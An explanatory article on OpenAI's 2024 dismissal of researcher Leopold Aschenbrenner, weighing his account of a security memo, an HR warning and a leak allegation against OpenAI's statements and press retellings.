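# The 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner from OpenAI and his memo on security against state theft

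## The people, the company and the order of events

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born researcher and investor who worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, from 2023 until the company fired him in April 2024. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology, and he later sent it to members of the board. He says the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI says the concerns he raised played no part in it, and told staff that he had leaked information. Nobody has published the memo, and Aschenbrenner is the main source for what happened to it inside the company.

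### Aschenbrenner and the superalignment team

The journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) traced Aschenbrenner's early career in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...*. The son of two doctors, he entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at 19. At Columbia he co-founded a chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and has put much of both into AI safety. He also did research on economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In February 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, a charity that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The exchange went bankrupt that November amid a giant fraud, and the fund's small team resigned the same day. Goldman notes that there is no evidence that anyone at the fund knew of the theft behind its money.

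By March 2023 he was writing about AI. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* he argued that hardly anyone was working seriously on how to control AI systems more capable than people. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do whatever a human brain can.) He counted about seven researchers working on the problem at OpenAI, out of roughly 400 employees. He opened a companion essay, *Want to win the AGI race?*, by arguing that if China reached AGI first, the resulting burst of scientific progress could give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. He was therefore thinking about foreign competition at about the time he joined the company, and quite possibly before.

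The exact date he joined is uncertain. Goldman gives only the year, 2023. In the March essay he qualified a remark about OpenAI's hiring with "from my understanding", which suggests that he did not yet work there. He had joined by 5 July, when OpenAI listed him as a contributor to a company announcement. He gave his fullest account of the dismissal in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, where he said that he left "right before my cliff", the date on which a new employee's first block of shares vests. Companies usually set the cliff one year after the starting date. If OpenAI did too, he started in the spring of 2023, not long after April.

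OpenAI announced the new team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. At the time, companies did this mostly by having people rate a model's answers and training the model towards the answers those people preferred. That works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner gave an example of where it fails: a model produces a million lines of complicated code that no human reader can check. The team was to find a method that would still work in such cases. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it at enormous scale to work on aligning systems far smarter than people.

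OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Three weeks later, Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the goal was to solve the problem by mid-2027. In December 2023 the team published its first results, a paper on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model without limiting it to the supervisor's level. Aschenbrenner co-wrote the paper. His job title may have been less scientific than this suggests. The New York Times called him a "technical program manager" in a report that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

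### What there was to steal

Aschenbrenner told Patel that in the memo he had warned about the theft of two kinds of property, model weights and "key algorithmic secrets". Thieves would target each in a different way.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and it accounts for much of the cost of developing a model. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing cluster for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, cost around $500 million to build. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, though they still need enough chips to run the model, which cost far less. They can also retrain the model to remove the developer's restrictions. But the weights are stored on guarded servers, so a thief has to break in or recruit someone with access, and then transfer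 very large files without anyone noticing.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. A thief who has only these must still find the chips and data and train a model from scratch. But the methods remain useful for later models, while stolen weights are a copy of one model and become less useful as better ones appear. Methods are also much easier to take, since one may fit in a chat message, a slide or the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. The hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 took this kind of information. According to The Star, the hacker took details of the technology from an employees' discussion forum but nothing from the systems where the company houses and builds its models. Protecting such secrets depends partly on deciding whom to trust, but federal and California rules bar OpenAI from refusing to employ people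 because of their nationality.

In the essay series he published after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner explained why a government would want either. He started from the premise that AI will soon speed up all of science and technology, including weapons. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of the series by another writer, he expected AI systems much smarter than people to give their owner a decisive military advantage. He also argued that however careful American developers are, it will hardly matter if somebody else steals the weights of an AGI and runs it without the same precautions.

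This argument is about future models, and not everyone in the industry thought it applied to existing ones. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society, though it might speed something up for a bad actor later. Even if she was right, there is a case for fixing security early, because defences against a foreign intelligence service take years to build.

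### Who could discipline whom

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and most of the staff moved there. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI wrote at the time that the subsidiary's "primary fiduciary obligation", the legal duty that comes before its others, was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over the company's later restructuring, quoted the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the duty to the mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The mission is to ensure that safe AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had invested billions but, Silicon UK reported, had no direct say in governance.

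This structure was still in place in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's *Our structure* records that the company replaced it on 28 October 2025, when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman and the executives under him ran the company, and they and their managers, with the human resources department, could warn or dismiss an employee. An employee who wrote to a director was therefore writing to a member of the body that supervised his bosses, while those bosses kept their power over his job. Until November 2023, the board also included Altman himself and Sutskever, a senior employee who jointly headed Aschenbrenner's team.

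### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Sutskever played a leading part in the removal. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and Altman. On 20 November 745 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who by then regretted his role, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November, under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo. Aschenbrenner and Leike did not sign the letter. Aschenbrenner told Patel that there had been pressure to sign. He thought the directors probably should resign because they had lost the trust of the staff, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them.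 In March 2024 a law firm's inquiry concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he regained his seat on the board.

### Timeline

Some of these events have firm dates, but others have only the approximate ones Aschenbrenner gave Patel. They spoke in the second half of May 2024, judging by Patel's remark that the departures of Sutskever and Leike were the previous week's news. "Last year" in the interview therefore means 2023.

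| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging system | Two unnamed people, in The Star |
| April 2023 | Executives tell staff about the breach | The same two people |
| Spring 2023, probably | Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI | Inference; he was there by 5 July |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the superalignment team | Documented by OpenAI |
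| About September 2023 | He writes the brainstorming document that OpenAI later treats as a leak | His word |
| 2023, month unknown | He writes the security memo and shows it to colleagues and some of the leadership | His word |
| A few weeks after the memo | Following "a major security incident", he sends it to a couple of board members | His word for the timing |
| Soon after that | He receives the HR warning, a formal reprimand for sending the memo to the board | His word |
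| 17–22 November 2023 | The board fires Altman, who returns within days | Documented |
| April 2024 | A company lawyer questions him and OpenAI fires him | Press reports for the dismissal; his word for the questioning |
| Mid-May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave; OpenAI dissolves the team | Documented |
| 4 June 2024 | He publishes the essay series *Situational Awareness*; Patel releases the interview | Documented |
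| 4 July 2024 | The New York Times reveals the breach and reports on the memo | Documented |

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a fuller copy of the same Times report, adds that executives gave the April breach notice to the board as well as the staff. The directors therefore knew of at least one security failure before any memo from Aschenbrenner could have reached them.

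OpenAI also fired Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, according to a report by the news site The Information that Silicon UK relayed. Izmailov had spent time on the superalignment team before moving to work on reasoning. Both dismissals reportedly followed an internal investigation into leaks. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Sutskever and Leike announced their exits within hours of each other on 14 May. Christiaan Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues...*, also listed Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders as recent departures among people concerned with safety.

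*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) dates *Situational Awareness* to 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner launched an investment firm at the same time to bet on the rapid progress the essays predicted. The firm managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026, before losing most of that within the month. He therefore had a financial stake in his views about the pace of AI from June 2024 onwards, and he told his story about OpenAI in an interview that also publicised the essays and the firm.

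It is unclear which "major security incident" led Aschenbrenner to write to the board. The Times reported that he sent the memo after the breach of early 2023 and had alluded to that breach on a podcast. But by his own account, the incident came a few weeks after he wrote the memo, and if he joined in the spring, the breach happened before he arrived. He may have meant the moment when staff learned of the breach, or another event. Patel has since added a footnote to his transcript withdrawing a link to an item that he says was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant.

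The other gap is the month in which the memo reached the board. The table lists the memo and the HR warning before the November crisis, but nothing Aschenbrenner told Patel confirms that order. The memo went to the board that was about to fire Altman if Aschenbrenner sent it before 17 November, or to the board that had just reinstated Altman if he sent it later in the year.

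## Aschenbrenner's account of why he was fired

Until June 2024 the public knew only that OpenAI had accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported the firings in April, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, but its reporters could not determine what he or Pavel Izmailov had leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his account in the interview that Patel released on 4 June. He discussed the leak allegation first, then the earlier security memo, and then the questioning that preceded his dismissal. His account involves two documents, which many later retellings confused, perhaps because both dealt with security.

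| | Security memo | Brainstorming document |
|---|---|---|
| When he wrote it | 2023, month unknown | About September 2023, in a day |
| Subject | OpenAI's weak defences against state theft | Preparedness, safety and security measures needed before AGI |
| Who received it | A few colleagues, a couple of leaders, later a couple of board members | Three researchers outside the company |
| What followed | The HR warning, in 2023 | The leak allegation, in April 2024 |

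### The security memo and the HR warning

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he showed the memo to a few colleagues and "a couple of members of leadership" weeks before he took it to the board. He said they mostly called it helpful, and he mentioned no objection from leadership at that stage.

What Aschenbrenner called a major security incident then prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. He did not identify the incident or the board members. The names would help because, until the November 2023 board crisis, the directors included Altman and Sutskever, who were also his bosses. Sending the memo to Sutskever would hardly have gone outside the normal chain of command.

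Within days, Aschenbrenner learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he said, where "apparently" suggests that he heard this second-hand. If he was right, the board was doing its job of supervising the company, and the executives may have objected more to its questions than to the memo.

HR then gave Aschenbrenner a formal warning. He said the stated reason was that he had shared the memo with the board, but that the HR employee also told him it was racist and "unconstructive" to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He did not say whether these remarks were part of the warning or only of the conversation.

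OpenAI could defend the first complaint by arguing that staff should take problems to their managers before writing to directors. That is a familiar rule, but an awkward one for a company whose board existed to supervise those managers. The second complaint judged the concern itself and, as Aschenbrenner reported it, judged it badly, since worrying about a foreign intelligence service is different from worrying about colleagues of Chinese descent. The HR department may have had a more sensible reason for the complaint, because it would have had to consider discrimination law if the memo proposed vetting or restricting staff by nationality. Aschenbrenner did not say whether the memo did.

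### The lawyer's questions and the search of his files

He told Patel that in April 2024, several months after the HR warning, someone pulled him aside for a chat with a lawyer that "quickly turned adversarial". It covered his views on AI progress and AGI, the level of security that AGI would need, whether the government should be involved, whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. The company's investigators then spoke to a couple of his colleagues, came back and told him that he no longer had a job. They had also gone through all his digital files from his time at OpenAI, he said, "and that's when they found the leak".

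Aschenbrenner's list of questions cannot be complete, and taken alone it makes the interview look like a test of political reliability. OpenAI also accused him of failing to say at first who had received the brainstorming document, so somebody must have asked him about that. He gave Patel the list as an example of "the kinds of questions" he had faced, and he naturally picked the ones that shocked him.

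Some of the questions also have a less sinister explanation. A lawyer looking for leaks a few months after a boardroom fight might well ask an employee which side he had taken. The question about government involvement matches one of the lesser charges, that he had told outsiders AGI would become a government project. If the investigators had read his messages before they questioned him, they may have been asking about what they had found. The question about loyalty is harder to explain this way, particularly since it covered his whole team.

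Aschenbrenner did not say what prompted the search. By his account, investigators found the shared document during the search, so it was not what first drew their attention to him. OpenAI may have targeted him from the start because of the memo, or it may have been searching more widely for leaks. The company dismissed Izmailov at about the same time, also for alleged leaking, which fits a wider search somewhat better, but it may still have searched some people's files more thoroughly than others'.

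### The brainstorming document

After the dismissal, Aschenbrenner and others pressed OpenAI to say what he had leaked, and he gave Patel what he described as the company's full response. In 2023 he had written a document with his ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need before it reached AGI. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's word for getting ready for the dangers of more capable models. He had sent the document to three researchers outside the company for feedback.

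Aschenbrenner said that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time" and happened constantly. He said he had checked the document for sensitive material before sending it, and had removed a mention of a future computing cluster from the outside copy. The document also linked to some internal slides, but he said the link did not work for people outside the company and he never sent them the slides.

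When he asked which part of the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line that mentioned "planning for AGI by 2027-2028" and "not setting timelines for preparedness". He replied that the date was not secret, because the company had announced the superalignment team with a four-year horizon a couple of months before he wrote the document. He added that Altman said such things in public all the time, and that he thought Leike had mentioned it on a podcast.

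The dates support his account. In July 2023, before Aschenbrenner wrote the document, Leike publicly gave mid-2027 as the team's target. Anyone following OpenAI closely could have guessed that it took 2027 and 2028 seriously.

His reply is weaker on two other points. The public deadline was for solving a research problem, and a team may set such a deadline well before it expects to need the answer, so writing that the company was planning for AGI by then goes a little further than the announcement did. He also did not address the second half of the line. It is hard to interpret without the document, but it may mean that OpenAI was planning for AGI within about four years and had set no dates for being ready. If so, outsiders could have learned something from it about the state of the company's internal planning that was not in the announcement.

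Even on that reading, the disclosure was minor. The line contains no algorithmic secret and would not have helped a competitor train a model. If OpenAI chose the most damaging passage when Aschenbrenner asked for an example, the rest of the document was less damaging.

Aschenbrenner did not supply the facts needed to judge how far the custom of sharing drafts excuses him. He did not say that he had asked anyone's permission. He took care to redact confidential material, but he decided by himself what was confidential. The three recipients and his former colleagues would know whether other researchers did the same.

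### The lesser charges

OpenAI also made what Aschenbrenner called "a couple of other allegations". One was that he had been unforthcoming during the investigation. He told Patel that at first he had not remembered who had received the brainstorming document, only that he had discussed its ideas with some outside researchers. He said the document was more than six months old and had taken him one day, and that sharing it had seemed too minor to remember. He had used Google Docs and his OpenAI email address, so the company could look up the recipients itself.

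This is plausible, though by the time of the interview he remembered the redacted cluster and the dead link very well. He had had some weeks to go over the matter, and losing his job over the document probably made him remember it better.

The other charge was that he had engaged on policy in a way the company did not like. The investigators cited conversations with a couple of outside researchers, one at a think tank, about his view that AGI would end up as a government project. They also cited a direct message, five or six months old, to someone he described as a friendly colleague. He did not deny any of this, but said he had discussed that view with lots of people in the field and had thought doing so was well within OpenAI's norms.

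By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI did not claim in the policy charge that these conversations revealed anything secret. It objected to an employee promoting his own opinion on whether the state would take over its main project, a subject of great commercial importance to the company. Plenty of employers would dislike that, but the objection is to his views and outspokenness, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's only concern was the handling of confidential information.

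### His claim about the cause

Aschenbrenner stated the link between memo and dismissal three times in the interview with Patel, and not quite in the same way.

Aschenbrenner first said that OpenAI had made it very explicit that the security memo was "a major reason for my being fired". He said the company told him the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner answered, "The warning I'd gotten for the security memo." This changed the stated cause from the memo to the warning he had received for it.

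About seven minutes later, Aschenbrenner put it more loosely: "They said I wouldn't have been fired if not for the security memo." Patel misheard him as saying that the company would not have fired him over the memo. Aschenbrenner then returned to his narrower claim that the case ended in dismissal because he already had a warning on his record, which he had received because of the memo.

The narrow version of Aschenbrenner's claim matches what many employers do, in that a first offence brings a warning and a second brings dismissal. On this version, OpenAI decided in April 2024 that he had committed an offence, the alleged leak, and dismissed him because he already had an HR warning. He would have kept his job without the warning, but OpenAI would have had no case to decide without the leak allegation (or the lesser charges). His claim is therefore compatible with OpenAI sincerely believing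 that he had leaked.

Whether it is fair to say that OpenAI fired him for the memo depends mostly on whether the company was justified in warning him about it. If the earlier warning had been for lateness, people would say that OpenAI fired him for leaking and took his record into account. But this warning was for telling directors about a security weakness. If employees were entitled to do that, OpenAI held a proper act against him, and he lost his job because of the memo, whatever the merits of the leak charge. If OpenAI had a sound rule against it, the dismissal looks more like ordinary escalation, though harsh for so small a leak.

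Aschenbrenner attributed the crucial remark to "they" and never said who made it. It matters whether the speaker was the lawyer, an HR employee repeating a standard procedure, or an executive who had been angry about the memo since the previous year. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

Many short versions of the story soon left out the leak. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* appeared within days of the interview. Its text was more careful than its headline. It called the memo episode a "contributing factor", quoted his statement in full and described the other document separately. Ben's Bites' *Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says he was fired in April 2024*, a link to the same article, gave the reason as "sharing a memo with the board". Futurism's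 *Puppet Masters* said OpenAI had fired him because HR had taken issue with the memo, which made an objection from 2023 the direct cause of a dismissal in April 2024.

The Indian broadcaster NDTV made a different mistake by treating the leaked document and the security memo as one text. Its article reported that OpenAI had explicitly told Aschenbrenner the leaked document was the reason for his firing, then supported this with his remark about the memo. A reader would conclude that he had sent his criticism of OpenAI's security to three outsiders, which he never described doing.

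More than a year later, Goldman, who distinguished between the documents, wrote that Aschenbrenner had argued the memo was "the real reason" for his dismissal. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner had called it "a major reason". The stronger phrase implies that the leak was a pretext, which he may well believe, but he did not say so to Patel. According to the New York Times report in The Star, he argued that the dismissal was "politically motivated", a vaguer claim that fits the questions about loyalty better than it fits the memo.

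The fullest sympathetic retelling came in June 2024 from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*. He warned readers that they had only one side of the story and sent them to the transcript. His summary nevertheless hardened the account in several places:

- He wrote that OpenAI "did not respond" to the memo. Aschenbrenner had said that the leaders who read it mostly found it helpful.
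- He wrote that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that the policy conversations were within the company's norms. Aschenbrenner had said that a few dozen former colleagues reacted to his story with "that's insane", which is sympathy from people who had heard it from him.
- He described planning for AGI in 2027–2028 as the superalignment team's official public mission. The mission was to solve alignment within four years.

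Mowshowitz also reported that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner it would not have fired him without the memo. This claim was better supported, because Aschenbrenner had used almost those words before he corrected himself. The looser wording is also true if Aschenbrenner's account is. It misleads only when people repeat it without the leak allegation, which makes the memo look like the whole explanation rather than one of two necessary conditions.

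### Aschenbrenner as a witness

Aschenbrenner told Patel several things that hurt his own case, which suggests he was not trying to make the memo look like the sole cause of his dismissal. He said that he "probably wasn't at my most diplomatic" about the memo and could have been more politically savvy. He admitted that he had raised security repeatedly and had probably been annoying about it. He also described other sources of friction. He had not signed the employees' letter during the board crisis, had pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments, and had questioned whether OpenAI should build the core infrastructure for AGI with authoritarian governments. He said the company could reasonably have told him it no longer trusted him to "toe the company line" and parted with him amicably.

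Patel suggested that OpenAI had treated the message to the board as part of the leak, as though its own directors were outsiders. That version would have helped Aschenbrenner's case by making OpenAI look far worse, but he immediately corrected Patel and said the leak allegation concerned only the brainstorming document.

Much of his account could in principle be checked. OpenAI should have a record of a formal warning. The Google Doc has a sharing history, the three outside researchers know what they received, and the leaders who read the memo know what they told him. A liar would usually avoid making so many claims that his former employer could check.

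As further evidence that his work was not the problem, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had promoted him only a few months before the dismissal, and that Sutskever had written something like "Leopold's amazing. We're lucky to have him" in support. Sutskever's praise is weak evidence of what the rest of the leadership thought, since The Information described the two men as allies. The HR warning dates from 2023, so the promotion probably came after it or at about the same time. That suggests the warning did not mark him for dismissal when he received it. It could also mean that the managers who promoted him were not the executives who resented the memo.

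Former colleagues mostly describe Aschenbrenner's manner as he does. One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was never afraid to "piss off the higher-ups", to a degree the researcher found alarming, and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, saw the good side of the same trait. When Aaronson's proposal for marking ChatGPT's output as machine-written was going nowhere, Aschenbrenner immediately offered to take responsibility for pushing it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he was "a bit of a speech deontologist", meaning that he believes in saying what he thinks, whatever the consequences.

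Two people told Goldman that they had overheard Aschenbrenner at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. If this is true, he casually gave away much the same sort of information that he says he removed from the brainstorming document. But the story deserves little weight, because both men denied it through spokespeople, the sources were anonymous, and the incident had nothing to do with OpenAI's stated grounds for firing him.

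However, Aschenbrenner had an interest in being believed, since the interview also promoted his essays and his investment firm. The firm's selling point was that he could see what others missed and, unlike people still employed at the AI companies, was free to talk about it. The story that OpenAI had punished him for being right about security helped him promote both. Goldman reported that some former colleagues suspected he had been laying the groundwork for the fund while still at OpenAI. If so, that would bear on his loyalty to the company, but hardly on whether HR had warned him the year before. He had also turned down equity that came with a restrictive agreement, so being free to speak cost him money even though it helped his firm.

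Patel introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend and later praised him for making a fuss when wealthier and better established colleagues had not. Patel also raised the obvious defence of OpenAI, that Aschenbrenner had gone "outside the regular chain of command", but then argued against it himself. Aschenbrenner replied only to the confusion about the leak. He never said whether OpenAI had a rule about writing to directors, or whether anyone had told him of one before he sent the memo.

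Aschenbrenner's claim that HR warned him is easier to believe than his account of what he was told in April about the warning's effect, because OpenAI could use its personnel files to disprove the warning if he had made it up. For the April remark, there is only his own report of what an unnamed person said at the meeting where he was fired.

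## OpenAI's account and what insiders told reporters

OpenAI has never published its own account of the April 2024 meeting at which it dismissed Aschenbrenner. Its public response to him consists of two sentences from a spokeswoman, which do not mention a leak, a warning or the board. The more detailed case against him came from an anonymous source and from Aschenbrenner himself.

### What the company said, and when

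The leak allegation became public in April 2024, when The Information reported the two firings, citing one person. No one at OpenAI made the allegation on the record, and The Decoder, a news site that picked up the story, noted that neither the company nor Altman had explicitly commented. The Information also noted that these were among the first staffing changes to become public since Altman had regained his board seat in March. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had fired the two men "after an internal power struggle". The firings did come after the struggle, but the phrase also hints at a motive.

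The company then said nothing for some weeks. In May it did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked about the series of departures among its safety staff, including Aschenbrenner's. In June, after his interview with Patel, it did not respond to Transformer either. More than a week after the interview, the blogger thezvi had still not seen OpenAI deny any part of it.

In early July, OpenAI responded to Aschenbrenner in the New York Times. Liz Bourgeois, a spokeswoman, said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's copy of the report. She added that OpenAI shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work".

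OpenAI seems to have made no further comment on the dismissal. When Goldman profiled Aschenbrenner in October 2025, she took the company's position from earlier news reports. OpenAI was more forthcoming when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

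OpenAI has not released the brainstorming document, the HR warning or the findings of its investigation. Employers seldom discuss the personnel files of people they have dismissed, partly because doing so invites lawsuits, and publishing the brainstorming document would reveal whatever was confidential in it. But without disclosing anything sensitive, OpenAI could have said that Aschenbrenner had no warning on his record, or that it would have dismissed him for the leak alone. Either statement would have contradicted him far more directly than the one it made.

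### How much the denial denies

In Bourgeois's first sentence, "this" presumably refers to Aschenbrenner's raising of concerns, but "lead to" is ambiguous. She may have meant that his security warnings had no influence on the decision to dismiss him, or only that they were not the offence for which OpenAI dismissed him. In the second case, they could still have influenced the decision through the HR warning.

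Goldman reported a broader denial, in which the concerns that did not lead to his departure included those he had raised with the board. If OpenAI did say that, it is harder to read the denial as covering his opinions on security but not the way he circulated them. But she quotes only the words "did not lead to his separation", so the mention of the board may be her own addition.

She also wrote that the company disputed his claims about its security and "the circumstances of his departure". The sentence the Times quoted is narrower and concerns claims about "our work". That phrase would naturally cover his criticism of OpenAI's research and security, but it does not obviously cover his account of the dismissal. The company may have told another outlet more, but in the words attributed to Bourgeois, it denied one causal claim and did not dispute his description of the HR warning, the lawyer's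 questions or the search of his files.

Bourgeois also gave no reason for the dismissal in the words the Times quoted. The report said that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking, but it gave him as the source. Goldman wrote that OpenAI was "officially citing" a leak, without saying who had cited it. Leaking was almost certainly the company's stated reason, since Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told employees so and he had no motive to invent an accusation against himself. No named executive has publicly said what he leaked or why it mattered.

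It is also unclear which of his later claims OpenAI rejects. He told Patel that managers would call security the company's top priority and then decline to spend serious resources on it. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, came close to replying when he told the Times that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". That does not contradict Aschenbrenner's complaint that the defences were still too weak to stop a foreign government, and the Times did not quote Knight on the memo or the firing.

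### "One red line"

On 4 June 2024, the day Patel released the interview, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter known as Right to Warn. They asked the companies, among other things, not to punish staff who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed. Four signatories worked at OpenAI at the time, and all four withheld their names. Lindsey Held, another OpenAI spokeswoman, responded that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial".

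Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the letter was a serious mistake, and thezvi quoted his reply at length. Achiam argued that disclosing a leading AI company's confidential information could be dangerous even if the person meant well. He described an informal agreement in which the companies allowed and even supported staff who voiced worries about AGI, as long as they observed "one red line" and shared nothing confidential. He feared the letter would destroy the trust that this freedom depended on.

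Achiam was speaking for himself and did not mention Aschenbrenner, but his account gives OpenAI's leaders a respectable motive for the dismissal. If they believed that the freedom of the whole safety staff depended on keeping secrets, they might have punished even a small breach severely, even if the security memo had not angered them.

Achiam's rule fits only part of the case that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI made against him. Sharing the brainstorming document would break the rule if the passage about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 was confidential, which is disputed. But the policy charge concerned his telling outsiders that AGI would end up as a government project, and Achiam described the companies as allowing that sort of talk. Either the bargain had more conditions than Achiam thought, or the investigators held Aschenbrenner to a stricter standard than his colleagues believed applied to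 them. Thezvi suspected the former, because OpenAI employees did not talk in public as if they had only one rule to follow.

### What colleagues told Fortune

Goldman spoke to more than a dozen people for her profile, including friends, former colleagues and investors. Aschenbrenner declined to comment. Many people expressed both admiration and wariness, and descriptions of him ranged from "scarily smart" to "brash".

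A former employee recalled first noticing Aschenbrenner when he gave a talk at a company-wide meeting, previewing themes he later published in *Situational Awareness*. Goldman does not say when this was or which themes he covered. If they included his views on AGI and the state, OpenAI had let him present those views to the whole company, and the later policy charge must have been about his airing them outside it.

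An AI governance researcher told Goldman that the essays mostly repackaged "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". Aschenbrenner could cite this as evidence that he had no great secrets to reveal. OpenAI could answer that common knowledge within a lab may still be unknown outside it, and that a company is entitled to decide when to share it.

Several researchers described the holiday party at which Aschenbrenner supposedly told Alexandr Wang how many AI chips OpenAI had, and one said that he did it "just straight out in the open". Both men deny it, and Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false". Goldman states that it had no connection with the firing. The story could be relevant only to Aschenbrenner's reputation, since a manager who had heard it might have been quicker to believe that he was careless with documents, but no source says that any manager had heard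 it.

By the time of these interviews, about eighteen months after the dismissal, Aschenbrenner was running a $1.5 billion fund. A former OpenAI governance researcher said that some people who worried about existential risk from AI had come to dislike him and "basically think he sold out". They may remember his manners in 2023 less kindly than they would have at the time. Others had reason to hold back, because Goldman granted anonymity to sources who feared the consequences of talking about powerful people in AI. None of the colleagues she quoted described the HR warning or the April investigation, so the profile is useful for learning what he was like to work with but contains almost nothing about why he lost his job.

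### Sutskever's deposition and the New Yorker

Sutskever ought to know more about the firing, since he led Aschenbrenner's team, sat on the board until the November 2023 crisis and still worked for OpenAI in April 2024. On 1 October 2025 he gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* posted online includes only some pages of that testimony. In those pages, the lawyers did not ask him about Aschenbrenner, the security memo or the firing, and he did not mention them.

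Sutskever testified about another memo, 52 pages of complaints about Altman that he had compiled at the independent directors' request before the board removed Altman. He sent it to those directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman. He testified that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". So in 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist thought it unsafe for the chief executive to know what he was telling directors. That makes it more believable that executives reacted badly when Aschenbrenner, a junior employee, wrote to board members. However, Sutskever was trying to get Altman dismissed, while Aschenbrenner, as far as anyone has said, only wanted better security.

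Sutskever's memo had a section alleging "subtle retaliation" against Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, after she gave Altman feedback. This is weak evidence of a habit of retaliation, because Sutskever got much of his material from Murati and admitted that he had not spoken to Diane Yoon, whom the memo described as present at Altman's meetings with Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

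Sutskever's deposition undercuts the popular theory, which thezvi considered highly plausible in June 2024, that Aschenbrenner's firing was a major factor in Sutskever's and Leike's decisions to leave. Asked under oath why he had left, Sutskever replied that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he did not mention the dismissal. The answer was polite, and he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. Even so, it is the only sworn statement on the subject in those pages.

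In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. A detailed summary by thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, mentions neither the memo nor the firing. Thezvi said he was skipping much that he had covered before, so the article may still discuss them. Two episodes he described are relevant to how far Aschenbrenner can be trusted.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep its promise to give the superalignment team 20% of its computing power. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that the real figure was between 1% and 2%. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputed the researchers' belief that it was saving its better chips for work that made money. The insiders' accounts support Aschenbrenner's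 criticism of the company on this matter and suggest that he did not make up his complaints to suit his quarrel, but they don't show what HR said to him.

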